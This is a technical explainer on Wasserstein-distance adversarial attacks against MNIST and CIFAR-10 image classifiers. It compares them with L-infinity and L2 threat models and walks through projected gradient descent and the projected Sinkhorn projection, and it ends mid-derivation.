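# Wasserstein adversarial attacks on image classifiers, compared with L-infinity and L2 attacks

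## Adversarial examples under L-infinity and L2 limits

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier output the wrong label. Researchers set a limit on the size of the change, and the way they measure size determines what kind of change an attacker can make. The two most common measures, L-infinity and L2, are based on how much pixel values rise or fall. A newer measure, the Wasserstein distance, is based on how much of the image's brightness moves and how far it moves across the image. Researchers turned to it because they were dissatisfied with the older two, and the standard attack used with L-infinity and L2 also works with the Wasserstein distance after one part is replaced.

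### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents each number as a pixel intensity between 0 and 1, and a colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network computes one score per class from this list. A final softmax function converts the scores into non-negative values that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the largest value becomes the label.

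Most experiments on Wasserstein attacks use two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They are 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images, with 784 values per image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. They are 32 by 32 pixel colour images, with 3,072 values per image.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a correctly labelled image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and succeeded on every network and every image they tried. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a classifier still got 51% of digits right after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had left them hardly readable, whereas optimised changes averaging about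 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to zero. Networks are still vulnerable after a decade of work on defences, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

### Threat models

This leaves open how small a change has to be. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a 3 with an 8, and the classifier would be right to answer "8". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that every defence come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In work on Wasserstein attacks, the attacker usually aims for any wrong label and has full access to the network (the "white-box" setting). The set of changed images the attacker may use (the capabilities) varies, and "threat model" often means only that set.

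The set of allowed images usually contains every image $x'$ with $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original image, $D$ is a chosen distance and $\epsilon$ is a chosen budget. This definition assumes that changes this small do not alter the true class, so any change in the predicted label must be the classifier's mistake.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They also insist on judging a defence only by its stated threat model. If a network is designed to withstand L2 changes up to 1.5, an attack that fools it with L-infinity changes below 0.1 is worth knowing about but does not break the defence. Similarly, a successful Wasserstein attack on a network trained against L-infinity changes reveals a limit on how far the training generalises, but does not refute the original claim.

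### The two balls

Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation, the list of changes to individual pixel values. Its two sizes are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ contains every image $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The L2 ball is defined the same way, but with $\|\delta\|_2$ instead of $\|\delta\|_\infty$.

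Suppose an attacker changes a four-pixel image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.95, 0.4). The perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.05, 0). Its L-infinity size is 0.1, the largest change to any pixel, and its L2 size is the square root of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025, which is 0.15. If the attacker instead raises only the second pixel, by 0.15, both sizes are 0.15. An L2 limit of 0.15 therefore permits both perturbations, while an L-infinity limit of 0.1 permits only the first. An L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so every pixel can change at once but none by much, whereas an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in one pixel.

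L-infinity and L2 budgets can't be compared directly. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity size of 0.3 and an L2 size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 under both.

The argument for L-infinity limits goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that, however many pixels they affect. The paper also explains why classifiers do respond. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and an attacker shifts each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. For a fixed $\epsilon$ and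 $m$, this effect grows with the number of pixels. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and 784 pixels, the sum rises by $196m$.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, the same quantity that training minimises, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image, repeating three operations:

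1. **Gradient.** Compute $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $x^{(t)}$ for the current image. The result has one number per pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.
2. **Step.** Move the image a fixed distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For L-infinity, this means moving every pixel by $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in $g$. For L2, it means dividing $g$ by its own length and multiplying by $\alpha$.
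3. **Projection.** If the new image lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest image inside, by ordinary Euclidean distance.

In one line,

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{B(x,\epsilon)}\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\, s^{(t)}\right), \qquad s^{(t)} = \mathrm{sign}(g) \ \text{ or } \ g/\|g\|_2 .$$

The second operation discards the gradient's length because the gradient can be far too short to use as a step. In AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks*, the gradients on sample images had lengths between 0.000002 and 0.003, in a 3,072-dimensional space where two typical points lie 18 to 40 apart.

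A single L-infinity step with $\alpha = \epsilon$ is the "fast gradient sign method" that Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version the field's standard test. On MNIST they started from a random point in the ball and took 40 steps of 0.01 under a budget of 0.3, which is enough to cross from the centre to the edge. This search is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks, so they restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points for several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though their evidence concerned L-infinity balls.

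Projection takes the least computation of any step in these attacks because the L-infinity and L2 balls have simple shapes. For L-infinity, the limit applies to each pixel separately, and the squared distance to be minimised is a sum with one term per pixel, so each pixel can be projected on its own. Clipping does this by lowering any value above $x_i + \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$ and raising any value below $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i - \epsilon$. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and a step moves the pixel to 0.63, clipping sets it to 0.6.

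An L2 limit applies to the perturbation as a whole, so the attacker scales the changes to all pixels together. Whenever the perturbation's length exceeds $\epsilon$, the attacker multiplies it by $\epsilon / \|\delta\|_2$, which gives the nearest point in the L2 ball. For example, with a limit of 0.1, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, becomes (0.06, 0.08). Under both L-infinity and L2 limits, a further clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Either projection takes one or two passes over the pixels, which is negligible compared with computing the gradient. Projection onto a set with a more complicated shape can be the slowest step of the attack.

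### Adversarial training and adversarial accuracy

The same attack also supplies a defence. In adversarial training, the developer runs the attack on each batch of training images and then updates the weights on the attacked images, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on images from the one-step attack on MNIST, which reduced the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry's group found that, at large perturbation budgets, a network trained this way fits the narrow set of images that a single step produces and has no resistance to PGD, so they trained on PGD images instead.

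Results are usually reported as adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under a given attack and budget. In the Mądry experiments, a normally trained MNIST network scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under the one-step attack with a budget of 0.3. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

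Adversarial accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. That same MNIST network scored 95.6% against one step, 93.2% against 40 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the worst image in the ball, and a weak attack can make that bound nearly useless. In the best-known example, defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded against it every time.

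### Small shifts and large norms

By 2019 the L-infinity and L2 limits had given the field a common test, but they matched human perception only loosely. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) observes that two images look alike if they are close enough in norm. However, images that look alike are not always close in norm. For example, moving a solid white vertical bar, 20 pixels tall, one pixel to the right on a black background turns 20 pixels black on one side and 20 pixels white on the other. A person would barely notice the shift, but it falls well outside both limits. Its L-infinity size is 1, the largest possible, and its L2 size is the square root of 40, about 6.3. For comparison, the Mądry group judged that L2 perturbations of 4.5 on MNIST were large enough to confuse a person.

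To measure the effect of this limitation, Engstrom's group rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels in each direction. They tried 775 combinations per image and counted an attack as successful if the classifier mislabeled any of the resulting images.

| Model | Clean images | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
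| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial training | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial training | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |

A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, so not all of these changes are subtle. But shifts alone reduced the L-infinity-trained MNIST model's accuracy to 34.13%, compared with 89.80% for the standard model. On MNIST at least, training against L-infinity changes made the network worse at classifying shifted digits.

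In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) tested MNIST models trained with a variant of L-infinity adversarial training. Accuracy was about 96% under PGD but less than 1% under rotations and shifts. The researchers also scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the altered copies fell within the norm limits.

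A perturbation with a small norm can also change what a person sees, for example by erasing one important edge, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes. Defenders of norm limits did not claim that the limits matched perception. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited, but value them because they are precise enough to test. They also think it almost certain that a network that fails under a norm limit will fail under more realistic conditions.

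Rotations and shifts were a poor replacement for norm balls as a general threat model. They are described by only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, which leaves out most of the ways an image can deform. Gradient-based search also works badly on them. Against the standard MNIST model, it left accuracy at 79.84%, while trying all the combinations reduced accuracy to 26.02%. A better threat model would be as broad as a norm ball and work with PGD, but would also treat a small movement as a small change.

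Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed limiting perturbations by Wasserstein distance, the minimum movement of pixel intensity, weighted by distance, needed to turn one image into the other. They modified PGD to use a fast approximate projection onto the Wasserstein ball, then used the resulting attack against MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and to train more resistant ones.

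## Measuring an image change by the cost of moving pixel mass

The Wasserstein distance treats the brightness of an image as mass that can be moved between pixels. A white pixel holds one unit of this "pixel mass", a mid-grey pixel half a unit, and a black pixel none. The cost of a move is the amount of mass times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance between two images is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because the process resembles shovelling a heap of earth into a new shape.

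### The 1-Wasserstein distance

The calculation first divides every pixel value by the image's total so that the mass adds up to 1. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, instead keep the pixel values unchanged and multiply the budget by the image's total. The two methods are equivalent when both images have equal mass. If the masses differ, dividing each image by its own total hides the difference in brightness, a loophole that later work closed.

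Two tables describe the move from an image $x$ to an image $x'$. The transport plan $\Pi$ has an entry $\Pi_{ij}$ for the mass that goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, with mass that stays put on the diagonal. The cost matrix $C$ has an entry $C_{ij}$ for the price of moving one unit of mass from $i$ to $j$. The distance is

$$W_1(x,x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j .$$

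The first constraint requires the plan to send from each pixel of $x$ exactly the mass that pixel holds. The second requires it to deliver to each pixel of $x'$ exactly the mass that pixel holds. The minimum matters because many plans produce the same image. For example, a plan that swaps the mass of two white pixels has a positive cost but leaves the image unchanged, so without the minimum an image could be a nonzero distance from itself.

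The cost and the constraints are linear in the entries of $\Pi$, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The program is large, though, with 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries in the plan for a 784-pixel MNIST digit.

Wong and colleagues set $C_{ij}$ to the Euclidean distance between the two pixels, so a step sideways costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. The "1" in "1-Wasserstein" is the exponent on that distance. An exponent of 2 would discourage long moves, because moving the same mass two pixels would cost four times as much as moving it one pixel. Wong and colleagues tried exponents from 1 to 5 in side experiments but used 1 for the main results, as did most later work.

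In a colour image, mass stays within its own channel. An attacker can shift the red layer relative to the green one, which produces coloured fringes, but can't turn red into green. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, show that the transport problem therefore splits into one problem per channel, and that the distance for the whole image is the sum of the three channels' costs when the image's total mass is 1. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, instead scale each channel to a total of 1 before adding the three distances, so budgets for colour images are not always directly comparable between papers.

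The Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ contains every image $x'$ with $W_1(x,x') \le \epsilon$. This set is much broader than rotations and shifts, since each bit of mass can move independently. It is also convex, so any weighted average of two allowed images is also allowed. For example, if one plan turns $x$ into $y$ and another turns $x$ into $z$, moving half of the mass by each plan produces the average of $y$ and $z$, at the average of the two transport costs. Convexity guarantees that PGD has a single nearest allowed image to project onto.

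Many recent papers with "Wasserstein" and "adversarial" in their titles study distributional robustness, where mass belongs to whole images instead of pixels. Each of $N$ images in a dataset typically carries $1/N$ of the mass, the attacker moves it to altered images, and the Wasserstein ball surrounds the data distribution instead of a single image. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) measure how far an image has moved by the L-infinity size of its change, so pixel positions don't affect the transport cost. Their budget limits a kind of average over the dataset, so an attacker can leave one image unchanged and change another more. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) look for the division of such a shared budget that causes the most misclassification. If the budget limits the largest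 change instead of an average, both versions reduce to the ordinary limit on each image.

### What a budget pays for

The budget limits the fraction of the image's mass that is moved, multiplied by the distance in pixels. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move half of the mass by one pixel, a quarter of it by two pixels, or 5% of it by ten.

The average pixel value in MNIST is 0.1307, so an average digit holds 0.1307 × 784 = 102 units of mass, or about as much as 100 white pixels. With a budget of 0.01, an attack can therefore move about one white pixel by one step, and with a budget of 0.5 it can make about fifty such moves. The number of moves depends on the digit's mass, so the same budget allows about half as many for a thin 1 with only 50 units.

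CIFAR-10 photographs are much brighter overall. Their average pixel value is about 0.47, which comes to roughly 1,450 units over 3,072 values. Researchers use far smaller budgets on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, where Wu's group tested budgets from 0.1 to 0.5. The largest budget Wu's group tested on CIFAR-10 was 0.005, enough to move about 7 units by one step. Wong's group reported CIFAR-10 results at 0.1, enough to move about 145 units by one step.

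Budgets also depend on resolution, because distance is measured in pixels. Shifting a digit by 1/28 of the image's width is a Wasserstein distance of 1 in a 28-pixel-wide image and 2 in a version with twice as many pixels per side. Some published figures also need converting. Hu and colleagues often report the budget multiplied by the number of pixels, so their "100" on MNIST is a budget of 100/784, or 0.128.

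### A six-pixel example

Wong's group illustrates the difference between Wasserstein and L-infinity changes with a single row of six pixels, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which is white on the left and black on the right. One change shifts the white block one pixel to the right, giving (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The other turns every pixel mid-grey, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both keep the sum of the pixel values at 3.

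| Change | W1 | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift right by one pixel | 1.0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Grey every pixel to 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 |

The shift moves all of the mass by one pixel, so it costs 1 × 1 = 1.0. An attacker could get the same image by leaving the second and third white pixels in place and moving the first one three places, to the far end of the block. That moves a third of the mass by three pixels, which also costs 1.0. No plan has a lower cost, because the cost is always at least the distance that the image's centre of mass moves, which is exactly one pixel here. For the same reason, shifting any digit by one pixel costs exactly 1.0, as long as none of it leaves the frame.

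Greying the row moves half of each white pixel's mass to the black pixels. This mass moves three pixels on average, so the cost is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Greying the row is a smaller change than shifting it in L-infinity and L2 distance, but a larger one in Wasserstein distance. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can grey the row but can't shift it, while a Wasserstein budget of 1 allows the shift but only part of the greying.

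L2 and Wasserstein distance rank the two changes in opposite orders only when the row is short. In a row of 28 pixels with the left 14 white, a one-pixel shift still has a Wasserstein distance of 1, an L-infinity size of 1 and an L2 size of 1.41. Greying the row now has a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 × 14 = 7 and an L2 size of 2.65. The shift is therefore smaller by both measures, though by different factors. The greying is still smaller in L-infinity, at 0.5 against 1, and would be for a row of any length.

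### How the balls relate

Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, object that L-infinity, L2 and similar norms ignore the structure of an image. Scrambling the pixels of an original and its altered copy in the same way leaves every such norm of their difference unchanged, but usually changes the Wasserstein distance between them. The set of images within a given norm distance of the original therefore can't replace the set within a given Wasserstein distance, or the reverse.

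There is one useful link, through the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. Levine and Feizi prove that on normalised images

$$\|x - x'\|_1 \le 2\, W_1(x,x').$$

Moving a unit of mass takes brightness from one pixel and adds it to another, so the L1 distance is at most twice the mass moved. Any mass that moves goes at least one pixel, so the mass moved is at most the Wasserstein distance. The L1 distance is therefore at most twice the Wasserstein distance, and this bound can't be improved. If an image has a total mass of 1, all in one pixel, and half of it moves to an adjacent pixel, the L1 distance is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.5.

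The size of a change in pixel values only weakly limits its Wasserstein distance, because a small amount of mass can move a long way. Opposite corners of an MNIST image are 27√2 = 38.2 pixels apart. Moving 1% of the mass from a corner to the next pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, and moving it to the opposite corner gives 0.38. If the receiving pixels start with the same value, the two changes have identical L1, L2 and L-infinity sizes.

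A Wasserstein ball also barely restricts any single pixel. On an average MNIST digit, a budget of 0.01 lets an attack turn a black pixel white by moving a white neighbour's mass into it. This is the largest possible L-infinity change, so even a very small Wasserstein ball contains images outside every L-infinity ball with a budget below 1.

The L1 bound also limits the L2 size. With a budget of 0.5, the changes to an average digit can add up to at most 102 units, and no pixel can change by more than 1, so the L2 size can't exceed √102, or about 10.1. That is more than twice the L2 size that Mądry's group thought could confuse a person.

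The black background of an MNIST digit shows the difference most clearly. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, an attacker can raise every background pixel to 0.3, including those in the far corners. Under an L2 limit of 1, the attacker can turn any single background pixel white. Neither limit requires the added brightness to come from elsewhere in the image. In a Wasserstein attack, it has to come from the digit, and moving it farther uses up more of the limit. Raising one pixel to 0.3 at a distance of ten pixels from the nearest stroke adds at least 0.3 × 10 / 102, or about 0.03, to the Wasserstein distance, ten times as much as raising a pixel right beside the stroke. Raising 600 background pixels to 0.3 would take 180 units of mass, more than the whole digit holds, so it is impossible under any Wasserstein limit. A completely black image has no mass to move, so the attack can't change it.

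In the examples that Wu and colleagues show, L-infinity and L2 attacks tend to alter the background, whereas Wasserstein attacks redistribute the pixel mass already in the image.

Photographs have mass almost everywhere, which gives a Wasserstein attacker far more freedom. Suppose an attacker takes 8/255 from every second pixel of an average CIFAR-10 image and adds it to the pixel's right-hand neighbour. Every pixel changes by 8/255, the L-infinity limit that the Mądry group used on CIFAR-10, but the Wasserstein distance is only about 0.033 because the mass moves just one pixel. If the attacker instead takes 8/255 from every pixel in the left half and adds it to the right half, the L-infinity and L2 sizes stay the same, but the mass moves 16 pixels on average and the Wasserstein distance rises to about 0.53. A Wasserstein limit therefore leaves more room for fine-grained noise that cancels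 out between neighbours than for moving brightness between distant regions.

### The cost of shifts, rotations and blur

To measure how common changes affect the new distance, Hu's group applied fixed amounts of translation, rotation and Gaussian blur to every image in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. The table gives the average L2 distance followed by the average 1-Wasserstein distance. It lists translation as a percentage of the image's width and blur as the width of the blurring window in pixels.

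| Change | MNIST, L2 | MNIST, W1 | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 5% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Translation, 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| Translation, 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 3.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation, 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation, 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 2.8 |
| Blur, width 3 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| Blur, width 5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
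| Blur, width 7 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |

Hu and colleagues warn that an L2 value can't be compared with a Wasserstein value. L2 adds up changes in pixel values, while the Wasserstein distance multiplies the share of pixel mass moved by the number of pixels it moves, so 5.2 in one isn't necessarily a larger change than 1.0 in the other. The CIFAR-10 L2 values can't be compared with the MNIST ones either. Two images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most √3,072 ≈ 55.4 in L2, and several CIFAR-10 entries are above that, so those images must have been on a different pixel scale.

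Comparisons within a column are sound, and they show two differences. The first is how fast the distances grow. Increasing the translation of an MNIST digit from 5% to 20% multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 4.2 but the L2 distance by only 2.0. The L2 distance depends only on whether the old and new strokes overlap, so it levels off once they no longer do, while the Wasserstein distance keeps rising with every pixel the digit moves.

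The distances also rank the changes differently. On CIFAR-10, a 5% translation has an L2 distance (41.0) well above that of even the strongest blur (31.3), but its Wasserstein distance (1.0) is less than half that of the same blur (2.2).

Most of these numbers are roughly what the definition predicts. Under a 5° rotation, mass six pixels from the centre moves about half a pixel, and the measured cost for MNIST is 0.5. The costs for translations are lower than expected. The MNIST translations are 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 pixels, and the cost should equal the distance moved if the digit stays in the frame, but the reported averages are about a quarter lower. Hu's group does not explain the gap.

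The table also shows that the budgets in use don't match the motivation for the threat model. Shifting a whole digit by one pixel produces a Wasserstein distance of 1.0, twice the largest MNIST budget that Wu and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10, the 5% translation produces a distance about 200 times their largest budget. The Wasserstein distance grows gradually as an image moves, as its proponents wanted, but these budgets are too small for an attacker to shift the whole picture. The attacker can only move a small part of the mass, or all of it by a small fraction of a pixel on average.

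Within that limit, the attacker can move the mass in ways that no shift or blur would. Hu and colleagues point out that common distortions are smooth, meaning that neighbouring bits of mass move in the same direction or spread out evenly from a point. The Wasserstein ball doesn't require this, so it also contains images in which mass moves left at one pixel and right at the next. In their view, a broad ball is harder to defend against than a short list of distortions, but the defender doesn't need to know in advance which distortion will occur. The accuracy of Wasserstein-trained models on actual shifts, rotations and blur is covered with the other accuracy results.

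### Flows between neighbouring pixels

The transport plan has an entry for every pair of pixels, and most pairs are far apart. The same distance has a much smaller description if the cost is the city-block distance, which counts horizontal and vertical steps and does not allow diagonals. A move of seven steps then costs the same as seven moves of one step each, so every long move can be split into moves between adjacent pixels without changing the total cost. Levine and Feizi take this description from a 2007 result by Ling and Okada.

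All that matters then is the flow, the net amount of mass that crosses each border between two neighbours. Write $\delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j}$ for the flow from the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ to its right-hand neighbour, and $\delta^{\downarrow}_{i,j}$ for the flow to the pixel below. A negative value means that mass goes the other way, and flows across the edge of the image are zero. The new image is

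$$x'_{i,j} = x_{i,j} + \delta^{\downarrow}_{i-1,j} - \delta^{\downarrow}_{i,j} + \delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j-1} - \delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j},$$

which is the old value plus what comes in from above and from the left, minus what goes out below and to the right. The distance is the smallest total flow that produces the new image:

$$W_1(x,x') = \min_{\delta} \sum_{i,j} \left( |\delta^{\downarrow}_{i,j}| + |\delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j}| \right).$$

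In a single row, only one flow is possible. The flow across each border is the original mass to its left minus the new mass to its left. For the six-pixel row, the shift has flows of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 0 across the five borders, which add up to 1.0. The greying has flows of 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 1.5. Both totals match the costs found earlier.

In two dimensions the flow is no longer unique. Sending mass around a square of four pixels and back to where it started adds to the total flow without changing the image. The formula therefore takes the minimum over all possible flows.

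For a 28 by 28 image, Wegel and colleagues count 1,512 flow values, compared with 614,656 entries in the full transport plan. A flow can't change the total mass, because whatever leaves one pixel enters another. Applying one flow after another gives the same result as applying their sum. However, a flow can take more mass from a pixel than the pixel has, leaving a negative value, so not every list of 1,512 numbers produces a valid image.

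Describing an image change as a flow of pixel mass is useful mainly because the Wasserstein distance becomes an ordinary L1 norm, measured on flows instead of pixels. Researchers can therefore reuse existing methods for L1 limits, and the first proofs of robustness to Wasserstein attacks relied on this.

The attacks by Wong's and Wu's groups use Euclidean costs, for which the flow form is not exact. A diagonal move costs 1.41 by Euclidean distance but 2 by city-block distance, since it takes two steps. That is the worst case. For any pair of pixels, the city-block distance is at least the Euclidean distance and at most √2 times as large, and the same holds for the two Wasserstein distances:

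$$W_1^{\text{Euclidean}} \le W_1^{\text{city-block}} \le \sqrt{2}\; W_1^{\text{Euclidean}}.$$

If a classifier assigns the same label to every image within a city-block distance of 0.1, it also does so for every image within a Euclidean distance of 0.1/√2, or about 0.07. Levine and Feizi therefore divide their guaranteed distances by √2 before comparing them with the attack by Wong and colleagues.

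## How the 2019 attack projects onto the Wasserstein ball

Wong and colleagues replace the usual projection in PGD with projected Sinkhorn, which approximates the projection onto the Wasserstein ball by repeating three short formulas. Clipping or rescaling can't find the nearest image in this ball, because even checking whether an image lies inside it requires solving a linear program.

### The step before the projection

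Each iteration begins with the sign-of-gradient step used in L-infinity attacks. Wu and colleagues report that the 2019 experiments used a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$ on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This step doesn't conserve mass. On a 784-pixel digit, it can change pixel values by 78 units in total, about three quarters of the mass of an average digit, and it can push black pixels below zero.

The attack then divides the original image and the stepped image by the sum of the original's pixel values, which gives $x$ and $w$ respectively. The values of $x$ add up to 1, but those of $w$ usually don't. The projection returns an image $z$ whose values add up to 1, and the attack multiplies $z$ by the original sum to get back to ordinary pixel values. Finally, it clips these values to between 0 and 1, which can push the image back outside the ball.

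The projection therefore has to turn a list of brightness changes into a movement of mass. If the step had brightened every pixel of the original by the same amount, an exact projection would return the original, because $z$ can't have more mass than $x$. The projection can preserve only differences in how much the step changed each pixel, which it does by moving mass from pixels the step darkened to nearby pixels it brightened.

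### The exact projection

The nearest allowed image is the solution of

$$\min_{z \ge 0,\ \Pi \ge 0} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j, \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \epsilon .$$

The first two constraints are those of the Wasserstein distance, with the new image $z$ as the destination. The third keeps the plan's transport cost within the budget. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so the projection is a quadratic program.

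For example, suppose a two-pixel image has all its mass in the left pixel, so $x = (1, 0)$, and the gradient step leads to $w = (0.4, 0.6)$. The pixels are one unit apart and the budget is 0.3. The only choice is how much mass $t$ to move to the right, which gives $z = (1-t,\ t)$ at a Wasserstein distance of $t$ from $x$. The objective is $(0.6 - t)^2$, which is smallest at $t = 0.6$, but the budget limits $t$ to 0.3, so the exact projection is $(0.7, 0.3)$.

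Real images are harder because the program for an MNIST digit has 614,656 unknowns in $\Pi$ and 784 in $z$. A general-purpose solver can handle one such program, but PGD needs a new projection at every iteration. The 2019 test procedure allows up to 200 iterations per digit, or two million projections for the 10,000 test images. Adversarial training with 50 iterations per image would need up to three million projections for a single pass through the MNIST training set. Wu and colleagues note that for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the plan has billions of entries, too many for most graphics cards to store.

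### Adding an entropy term

Wong and colleagues borrowed a shortcut from a 2013 result by Marco Cuturi, who had shown that a small extra term makes the Wasserstein distance itself much faster to approximate. They add the same kind of term to the projection:

$$\min_{z \ge 0,\ \Pi \ge 0} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - z\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} \log \Pi_{ij},$$

with the same constraints as before. The sum is the negative of the plan's entropy, and it is lowest when the plan spreads mass evenly. If a pixel holding one unit of mass keeps all of it, its contribution is 0. If it splits the mass between two destinations, the contribution is −log 2, or −0.69, and with 25 equal destinations it is −3.22. The program therefore favours spreading, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly: the larger $\lambda$ is, the less the term counts.

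What the term buys is a simple form for the solution. To find it, multiply the objective by $\lambda$, which doesn't change the minimiser, and attach a multiplier to each constraint: $\alpha_i$ (no longer the step size) to the mass leaving pixel $i$, $\beta_j$ to the mass arriving at pixel $j$, and $\psi \ge 0$ to the budget. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Pi_{ij}$ to zero gives

$$\psi C_{ij} + 1 + \log \Pi_{ij} - \alpha_i - \beta_j = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Pi_{ij} = e^{\alpha_i}\, e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1}\, e^{\beta_j}.$$

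Doing the same for $z_j$ gives $z_j = w_j - \beta_j/\lambda$. Each entry of the plan is the product of a number for its row, a number for its column and a factor that shrinks with distance. For MNIST, 784 values of $\alpha$, 784 of $\beta$ and one of $\psi$ determine the whole plan.

Substituting these expressions back in leaves the dual problem, which is to maximise

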